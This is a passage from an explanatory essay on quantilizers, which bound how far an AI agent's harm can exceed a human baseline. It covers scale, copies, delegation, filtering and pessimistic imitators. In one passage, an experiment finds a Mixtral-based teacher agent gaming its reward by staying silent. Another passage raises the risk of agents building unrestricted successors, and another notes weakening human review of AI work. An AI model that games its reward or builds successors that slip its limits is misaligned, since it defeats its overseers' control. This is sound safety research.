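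The HEART method, discussed earlier, estimates that ordinary errors are up to about 17 times as likely on an unfamiliar task. Suppose people do serious harm in one familiar decision in a million, are 17 times as likely to do so in an unfamiliar one, and face an unfamiliar decision once in a thousand. Their average rate is still almost exactly one in a million, which gives a ceiling of one in 10,000 at q = 0.01. If the agent works only in unfamiliar situations, the correct ceiling is one in 590.

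Dai's concern is moral judgment. Nobody has a comparable multiplier for it, and crime and accident records provide little evidence of how reliable it would be in new situations.

### The same action by a machine

So far only the probabilities have changed. The hidden cost of an action can also change when a machine takes it. Suppose that no action does more than M times as much hidden harm when the machine takes it as when a person does. The baseline that belongs in the theorem is then at most M times the measured human one, so

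expected hidden cost ≤ M × k/q.

For some harms M is below 1. An agent that only sends text can't stab anyone or fall asleep at the wheel, so its baseline should exclude most homicides and road deaths. For the hurt caused by a rude letter, M is probably about 1, since the letter hurts about as much whether a person or a machine wrote it.

M is larger for mistakes that continue until somebody finds them. Suppose a clerk starts calculating refunds wrongly and an audit finds the problem after 30 days. At 100 refunds a day, the clerk has made 3,000 mistakes. An agent that processes 10,000 a day has made 300,000, so the same decision costs 100 times as much. At q = 0.01, the agent may also be 100 times as likely to make that decision, which would multiply the expected cost by 10,000.

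Speed also helps with repairs. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes a routine software upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of the company's AI training jobs. An engineer gave Claude, Anthropic's AI model, access to the computers, and it found the setting responsible and confirmed a fix in about two hours, work that would normally have taken people two or three days. If audits became as fast as the work they check, M for the refund mistake could return to about 1.

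The same incident shows how much access matters. Upgrading is a very ordinary human action, and a bad upgrade on one laptop wastes an afternoon. When the same choice affects thousands of machines, it does thousands of times more harm, even though the person making it is no more careless. As with the pilots, a low human rate of harm may partly reflect how little most people have access to.

### Many copies

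Running a thousand copies of an agent multiplies the expected harm by a thousand if each copy's harm adds to the total. This holds even when all the copies make the same mistake at once, because the expected value of a sum doesn't depend on whether its parts are correlated. It fails when the harm comes from many copies doing the same thing at once, as in a market crash.

Suppose one trader in a hundred would sell everything on a given day. The table shows the chance that three traders, or three copies of a quantilizer with q = 0.1, all do so on the same day. It assumes the worst case, in which selling everything ranks highest.

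| Who decides | Expected number who sell | Chance that all three sell |
|---|---|---|
| Three independent people | 0.03 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Three copies that draw separately | 0.3 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Three copies that share one draw | 0.3 | 1 in 10 |

The expected number of sellers rises tenfold in both quantilizer rows, as the bound allows. The chance that all three sell rises a thousandfold with separate draws and a hundred thousandfold with a shared draw. Real traders do panic together, so the chance that all three humans sell should be higher than one in a million, but traders don't usually all act on a single random number.

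A designer could restore the guarantee by treating all the copies' actions as one joint decision. The base distribution would then have to describe what many people do at the same time, and the limit of 1/q would apply to the whole group. If a thousand copies instead draw separately, each would need q = 0.998, which is almost pure imitation, to keep the combined factor at 10.

### Fewer chances to stop

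People often abandon harmful projects partway because they lose their nerve or a colleague asks an awkward question. If they have a 10 percent chance of stopping at each step, only 12 percent complete a harmful project of 20 steps, and 0.5 percent complete one of 50. An agent that never abandons a project would cause about 8 times as much harm with 20-step projects and 194 times as much with 50-step projects.

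A quantilizer that samples a complete human policy keeps some of these checks. The policy includes any second thoughts the person would have had at step 12, but not the colleague's question, which comes from outside it. An agent that samples only the decision to begin, and leaves the rest to software that carries out orders, loses both checks.

How often a person can intervene depends on how they use the agent. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzes about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, a tool that writes and runs software on a user's instructions. Each instruction set off about 10 actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. Claude took about 8 actions per instruction when users kept control of how the work was done, and about 16 when it made most of the decisions about what to do. A person doing the same work alone would have been present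 for every action, so delegation removes most of the moments when they might have had doubts. People would probably supervise a useful quantilizer in much the same way, although Claude isn't one.

Review of finished work can weaken too. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and that human review had become a bottleneck. The company cautions that lines of code overstate the productivity gain, but reviewers still have to read them. In one month, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes, which the engineer in charge estimated would have taken a person four years.

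Suppose reviewers catch 90 percent of the harmful errors in the code they read. If the volume of code grows eightfold and they can read only an eighth of it, the share of errors that escape rises from 10 percent to 89 percent. Anthropic also has Claude review proposed changes, and found that this would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. If an automated reviewer caught a third of the errors that got past people here, 59 percent of all errors would still escape. Each change would then do almost six times as much harm on average as when people read everything, even if its author were as careful as before.

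Anthropic's staff also correct Claude or take over from it less often than they did a year ago. The company treats this as a sign that Claude makes fewer mistakes, and Claude's rising success rates support that interpretation. But staff may also be watching less closely, and the rate of corrections alone can't distinguish fewer mistakes from less oversight.

### Handing the task to an optimizer

One human action, handing a task to a powerful optimizer, could let a quantilizer bypass the design altogether. In 2015, MIRI supposed that this could count as bizarre under γ, in which case a quantilizer would avoid it even if the optimizer served the goal extremely well. That assumption was reasonable when people had no capable AI agents to hand their work to.

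By 2026, people routinely delegated at least one kind of work, programming, to AI systems. That May, Anthropic could trace more than 80 percent of the lines of code it merged into production to Claude, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, hadn't written code by hand in eight months, according to *The head of Claude Code hasn’t ‘written a line of code by hand’* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

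Anthropic sells Claude, and its staff are presumably among the heaviest users of AI anywhere, but the habit of delegating work to AI has spread beyond the company. Anthropic analyzed sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. After software jobs, the largest groups worked in business and finance, the arts and media, management, and science. Writing and data analysis grew from about 10 to 20 percent of sessions over those seven months. Everyone in the sample had already chosen to use the tool, so these figures don't measure the share of all workers who delegate.

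If a share d of people would hand a task to an AI agent, a quantilizer may do so with probability up to d/q:

| Share of people who delegate | Limit at q = 0.1 | Limit at q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 | Always |
| 1 in 2 | Always | Always |

MIRI's assumption fits the first row. The last row is probably closer for software in 2026, at least at companies like Anthropic. The limit on how often a quantilizer delegates disappears once d reaches q, so with a smaller q it disappears at a lower d.

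This would matter less if people handed over only the routine parts of a task. They do keep some control. In Anthropic's sessions, users made about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do and 20 percent of those about how to do it. An assistant that works this way is very different from the ruthless maximizer in the original objection. Giving that maximizer a bank account and no supervision may still be as bizarre as MIRI supposed, so γ offers some protection against that worst case.

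But a quantilizer selects among the ways people delegate. If U counts finished work per hour, the highest-ranked cases may be ones where the user gives an agent broad permissions and never looks at the result. Selecting for success might also help, by favoring users who understand the task. In Anthropic's data, people who knew the subject got about 12 actions from each instruction, compared with 5 for novices, and their sessions succeeded about twice as often by the strictest measure. A successful session isn't necessarily a safe one, though, and Anthropic couldn't observe what happened to the work afterward.

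Delegation also makes the human baseline cost depend on the safety of other AI systems. If delegated jobs have an average hidden cost C and other human actions have an average of k₀, then

k = d × C + (1 − d) × k₀.

Suppose half of the people doing a task delegate it to an AI agent, which causes 1 disaster per million jobs, and the others do it themselves and cause 3 per million. The baseline is 2 per million. Then a developer replaces the agent with a more powerful one that causes 1,000 disasters per million jobs. The baseline rises to about 500 per million, and the ceiling at q = 0.01 rises from 0.02% to about 5%, even though people are still giving the same instructions.

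People would presumably stop using an agent once they saw it cause disasters at that rate. They would be much slower to notice one disaster in 100,000 jobs, which would still more than triple the original baseline. They might not notice at all if the harm appeared only years later. For example, Anthropic raises the possibility that if AI systems build their successors, rare misbehavior in today's models could become more frequent from one generation to the next while people understand it less.

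## Can the human baseline be made safer before it is used?

A designer who finds the human baseline cost too high can try to lower it before the quantilizer ranks any actions by screening out some actions, sampling from more careful people, or taking away the means of doing harm. Each of these changes the base distribution γ, and the cost bound then applies to the new γ in the same way.

### The arithmetic of screening

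Suppose a filter keeps a share m of human actions, weighted by their probability, and removes a share f of the human baseline cost k. (Here m is the share the filter keeps, not the share of dangerous people as before.) The surviving actions carry a hidden cost of (1 − f)k, and their probabilities add up to m. Dividing by m makes them add up to 1 again, so

new baseline = k × (1 − f)/m.

A filter makes the human baseline safer only if it removes a larger share of the harm than of the actions. One that removes 60 percent of the actions but only half of the harm raises the average harm of the remaining actions by a quarter.

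In the example where 3 of every million human plans are disastrous, a filter might reject 5 percent of all plans, including 99 percent of the disastrous ones. About 3.2 in every 100 million of the remaining plans would then be disastrous.

| Base distribution | q | Ceiling on the chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 0.01 | 3 in 10,000 |
| Filtered | 0.01 | 3.2 in a million |
| Filtered | 0.0001 | 3.2 in 10,000 |

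So q can be 100 times smaller with nearly the same cost bound. If scores follow a bell curve and the filter doesn't change its shape, lowering q this much raises the average gain from 2.67 to 3.96 standard deviations.

The last row already assumes that the disasters the filter missed rank highest. In that case, a maximizer using the same filter would be certain to choose a disaster.

The designer should filter plans before ranking them. Suppose they instead draw from the top 1 percent of unfiltered plans and redraw until the filter approves one. If the filter rejects 90 percent of those plans, the final draw comes from 0.1 percent of human behavior, and any harm the filter misses can become 1,000 times as likely. Filtering first keeps that factor at about 105. Ranking first but doing nothing after a rejection, rather than redrawing, keeps it at 100.

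### Harm that a filter can't recognize

Designers can filter out only the harms they know how to look for. Let u be the share of the baseline that comes from harms the filter can't detect. Even if the filter removes every other harm, the new baseline is at least k × u/m, so q can shrink by a factor of at most m/u.

| Share of harm the filter can't recognize, u | Largest possible reduction in q, if m = 0.95 |
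|---|---|
| 50% | 1.9 times |
| 10% | 9.5 times |
| 1% | 95 times |
| 0.1% | 950 times |

Testing the filter won't reveal u, because the tests use known kinds of disaster. If the filter catches 99 percent of those, but a tenth of the harm is of a kind nobody has thought of, the true f is 89 percent. At q = 0.0001, the ceiling is then 34 in 10,000, about eleven times what the designer calculated. Catching 99.9 percent of the known disasters would lower the ceiling by only about 7 percent.

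Screening also raises the share of baseline harm that is unrecognized, from 10 percent to 92 percent in this example. The baseline is then much lower, but the designer has far less evidence about it.

### Careful people at one narrow task

Sampling careful people can remove harms that nobody has named, because such people avoid many of them without instructions. Narrowing the task also helps, because it leaves fewer ways to do harm and because thousands of similar decisions make a more informative record than thousands of unrelated ones. The HEART figures suggest that familiarity with a task could lower error rates by a factor of up to 17, which would allow q to be reduced by the same factor if errors were the only hidden harm.

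Restricting the base to careful specialists reduces its variety. Suppose the specialists score the same on average as everyone else, but their scores vary only half as much. With the whole population as the base, q = 0.1 gives a gain of 1.75 standard deviations. To match that gain with the specialists, q has to be about 0.0006, which is 160 times smaller. Their baseline harm must therefore be 160 times lower to keep the same ceiling on harm.

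If the specialists are also better at the task, with an average score one population standard deviation higher, q = 0.17 is enough to match the same result. So the best base is a group that is both careful and skilled, and carefulness alone may not justify the loss of variety.

A commenter on *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggested starting from ordinary ability and raising it gradually. The designer would ask a model for the work of a pretty good biologist and train the model on the results, so that the model's standard of pretty good work rises. But if each round keeps the best tenth, three rounds can make an act 1,000 times as likely as among the original people, just as a single draw at q = 0.001 can. Jermyn didn't find the idea very comforting, because a continuous path could plausibly lead from a median human to a very dangerous model.

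### Cutting off the top of the ranking

If the worst plans might rank highest, it seems sensible to discard the very top as well as the bottom. A designer could skip the top-ranked 0.1 percent of plans and draw from the next 1 percent.

The standard theorem gives no reason to switch to the new band. Each plan in that band is still 100 times as likely as it was for a human, and all the harm could be there, so the bound on expected harm stays at 100 times the human baseline. Switching also lowers the average score.

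The benefit depends on where the harm actually lies. If the designer skips a fraction t at the top and draws from the next q, then

expected hidden cost = k × (h(t + q) − h(t))/q,

where h is again the share of harm above a given point in the ranking. This is lower than before only if the skipped plans carry more harm than the equally wide strip the designer lets in at the bottom. Three earlier examples give very different answers for q = 0.01 and t = 0.001:

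| Case | Multiplier without the cut | Multiplier with the cut |
|---|---|---|
| Norwegian drivers, ranked by speed | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| 1,000 funds, with ten frauds at the top | 100 | 90 |
| A million plans, with ten disasters at the top | 100 | 0 |

The cut barely helps with the drivers because danger rises gradually with speed. It removes only one of the ten frauds, and the other nine are among the next ten funds. It removes every disaster from the million plans because the disasters all fall within the slice the designer discards.

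Cutting off the top therefore requires an assumption that the theorem doesn't make, such as that disasters occupy only the most extreme scores, or that U's errors grow quickly as scores rise. A designer who knew exactly how the errors were distributed could go further and pick the single best percentile, with no random draw, but that would be fragile. Suppose they believed that only the top ten plans were disastrous and always took the eleventh. If the eleventh were disastrous too, disaster would be certain. If it were the only other disastrous plan, a random draw from the 10,000 plans after the top ten would reduce the risk to 1 in 10,000.

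How much usefulness is lost by skipping the top-scoring plans depends on how scores are distributed. If scores follow a bell curve, skipping the top 0.1 percent lowers the average gain only from 2.67 to 2.56 standard deviations. If they follow the heavy-tailed distribution used earlier for investments and scientific ideas, it lowers the average from 10 times the human level to 7.3 times, because much of the value lies in the few skipped plans.

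### Keeping only part of the behavior human

A quantilizer limits all departures from human behavior, including those that can't hurt anyone. MIRI describes Taylor's targeted-impact variant as having low impact in some restricted domain without needing low impact overall.

Jermyn doubted that this differs from ordinary quantilizing because he found the condition at the end of Taylor's section on targeted impact to be exactly the same. If the agent follows the same rule, it gets the same results, with the same ceiling and the same trade-off.

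A different rule could produce the effect that MIRI describes. Suppose the hidden cost of a delivery depends only on the driver's speed. The agent could draw its speed from the human distribution and then take the best route for that speed. Its expected hidden cost would equal the human baseline, even if people take the best route only once in a thousand trips. An ordinary quantilizer might need q = 0.001 to take that route every time, and its expected hidden cost would then be bounded only at 1,000 times the baseline.

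The proof is the same as before, except that the limit of 1/q applies to each speed rather than to each complete plan. But the proof now requires all the hidden cost to come from speed. If the best route passes a school and U doesn't include the danger to children, the agent may take that route on every trip, and the theorem doesn't bound the resulting harm. The designer gets a much more useful agent but loses protection against harms outside the chosen domain.

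### Declining to act

An agent can also avoid harm by doing nothing. If doing nothing has a value of zero, the agent should decline to act whenever its guarantee of expected U minus k/q is negative for every q.

If the average human plan is worth no more than doing nothing and scores follow a bell curve, the best guarantee is positive only when k is below about 0.4 standard deviations of U. Above that, no choice of q makes it positive, because a smaller q raises the possible harm faster than the score.

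Declining is most useful when a few situations cause most of the harm. Suppose people cause a disaster once in 10 million decisions in ordinary situations, but 3 times in 10,000 in the most dangerous 1 percent. The average is about 31 in 10 million. An agent that declines in the dangerous situations has a baseline disaster rate about 31 times lower and still makes 99 percent of the decisions.

The situations in which an agent declines to act may be the ones where people most need help, such as an emergency in a control room. Declining keeps the agent from adding its own mistakes, but somebody else still has to deal with the emergency. Doing nothing may also lead to deaths, in which case the designer has to count it as an action with its own harm.

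A designer could misuse this option to meet a risk tolerance without making the agent's individual actions any safer. If people accept one disaster per million decisions and humans cause three, an agent that imitates humans but acts only a third of the time meets the target on average.

### Rare and never

The remedies so far mostly make harmful acts rarer. If an act is instead impossible under the human baseline, a quantilizer will never take it for any positive q, because it takes an action a with probability at most γ(a)/q, where γ(a) is the action's probability under the baseline.

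| Human probability of the act | Limit at q = 0.01 | Limit at q = one in a million | Limit at q = one in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1,000 | Certain |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If no human would ever carry out a sequence of actions, quantilizing every step still gives that sequence a probability of zero.

A record with no harmful acts can't prove that their probability is zero, since the rule of three always gives an upper bound above zero. The designer needs a reason why the act can't happen, and the most reliable way to get one is to limit the available actions. For example, an agent with no access to a bank account can't transfer money from it, whatever q is.

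This limits the agent's own acts but not their consequences. An agent that can only write letters may still persuade someone else to make the transfer. If one human letter in a million would do so, the outcome is rare but possible, and the quantilizer can make it up to 1/q times as likely. Blocking indirect routes too would make the agent much less useful, since most valuable letters are meant to get somebody to do something.

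The Kullback–Leibler penalty described earlier, which limits how far one distribution moves from another, also keeps impossible outcomes impossible. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) point out in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that this holds for any agent whose divergence from the base is finite. They show that total variation distance, another common measure, lacks this property. An agent allowed a distance of 0.01 could shift 1 percent of its probability to an act that no human would take. Even when the base is perfectly trustworthy, only the actions that maximize the agent's reward gain probability under a total variation limit.

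### People who never attempt an act

The true γ gives zero probability to acts people would never take, but a system that learns γ from examples has to infer which acts those are. Cohen and colleagues show how this can go wrong. They consider an agent that pursues an imperfect reward while staying close to a model of trusted people. The model weighs every explanation that fits its observations, so in an unfamiliar situation it still gives a small probability to many acts those people would never take, especially simple ones. The agent can build its whole strategy on that small probability.

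They proved that after any simple event that has never happened before, some strategy with almost the highest possible reward diverges only slightly from the model. This holds however safe the people were, and more data helps extremely slowly.

A small experiment showed part of the same pattern. An agent based on the language model Mixtral played a teacher, and its reward was higher when the student's replies sounded positive. It learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. Another language model judged the unmodified teacher better in 85 to 89 percent of comparisons. Staying silent required little divergence from Mixtral, although the researchers doubted that even one in 22,000 human conversations would contain such a teacher.

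The proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator. It keeps a set of the most plausible models of the people it imitates and gives each action the lowest probability that any of those models assigns. If the set is large enough, it contains the true model with high probability. When it does, the imitator never overestimates the chance that a person would take an action, so it gives zero probability to any action whose true probability is zero.

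The same inequality would extend the cost bound to a learned base. If the imitator's probability of taking action a is at most γ(a), and the quantilizer multiplies that probability by at most 1/q, then the quantilizer takes a with probability at most γ(a)/q. The system wouldn't need an exact value for γ.

Because the imitator always takes the lowest estimate, its probabilities may add up to less than 1. The shortfall is the probability that the agent asks a person for help. Cohen and colleagues cite a proof that the cubes of these shortfalls have a finite sum over all time, so requests become rare, but perhaps slowly. For example, the probability of asking at decision t could be 1/t^0.4. After a million decisions, the agent would then have asked about 6,600 times and would still be asking about once every 250 decisions.

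They conclude that if developers could faithfully approximate this imitator, and if the people it imitates never attempt some act X, then staying close to the imitator could prevent even a superhuman planner from doing X. Nobody knows how to build a practical version. Using several models to stand in for the full set might help, but where a catastrophe is possible, the researchers hesitate to endorse this without a strong argument that the models cover all the relevant possibilities. The method could also limit superhuman ability, and it needs people available to answer requests.

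The condition that people never attempt X is hard to meet for ordinary crimes. Somebody commits fraud every day, and even carefully selected airline pilots have deliberately crashed planes full of passengers. The condition is more plausible for a small group of trusted people and a specific act that none of them has any motive to attempt. They don't need to be good in every respect, as long as they avoid the particular outcome the designer fears.

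### Newer ways to limit an agent

In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) propose an agent that leaves unprecedented acts to trusted mentors, who may be people or other AI systems. The real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent also thinks a large loss, −L, is possible. After a long run of good rewards, it therefore risks losing much more than it could gain by trying something new. A mentor takes over whenever the agent's predicted value falls to −1 or below.

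They proved that if L is large enough, the agent never causes a given event until a mentor has caused it. The required L doubles with each extra bit in the shortest program that recognizes the event, so an event whose program is 20 bits longer needs an L about a million times larger.

A single bad precedent doesn't necessarily remove the protection. Under the paper's formula, setting L to 1,000 times the required minimum would leave at least the first 36 occurrences to mentors. After enough precedents, though, the result no longer limits how often the agent causes the event. A quantilizer, by contrast, might be the first to do something harmful, but it keeps rare acts within a fixed multiple of their human rate.

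The new design isn't computable in its exact form. It also blocks useful novelty along with harmful novelty, so the agent can't be the first to achieve something beyond every mentor's ability. The agent might also build a successor without the same restrictions. *Embedded Agency* raises a similar problem for quantilizers, which have no special reason to preserve their method in the agents they create. Excluding agent creation from γ would prevent this, but it would also rule out any task that requires creating agents.

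A writer for Forethought, a research organization, said in a reply to a reader that how to train a quantilizer is still an open problem. Some practical methods select from a base distribution in related ways. The planner in *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (2026) multiplies each action's probability under a model of past behavior by e^(U/β), where U is the action's score, then rescales the results to add up to 1. With a very large β the planner imitates past behavior, and with a β near zero it picks the highest-scoring action. If U always lies between 0 and 1, no action can become more than e^(1/β) times as likely, so β = 0.217 has the same ceiling on harm as q = 0.01. Taylor's optimality result implies that a quantilizer with that ceiling would score at least as well. The past behavior needn't be human, and the planner only estimates it.

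*Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) instead changes how an agent chooses among N draws, taking the answer with the highest cautious estimate of reward rather than the highest ordinary one. This may avoid answers that score well only because the reward model's estimates are uncertain. The ceiling is still N times the baseline, as with the best-of-ten method described earlier.

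Making the reward more cautious may tempt developers to abandon the base. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports that agents trained on an ordinary reward model did much better with a penalty for leaving the base. Agents trained on a pessimistic one won 40.8 percent of comparisons without the penalty and 36.0 percent with it. Removing the penalty also increased their divergence from the base, from 11.6 to 114. If that figure is in natural-logarithm units, their typical output was about 10^49 times as likely as under the base. At that distance, the safety of the base no longer matters, and any protection has to come from the reward model.
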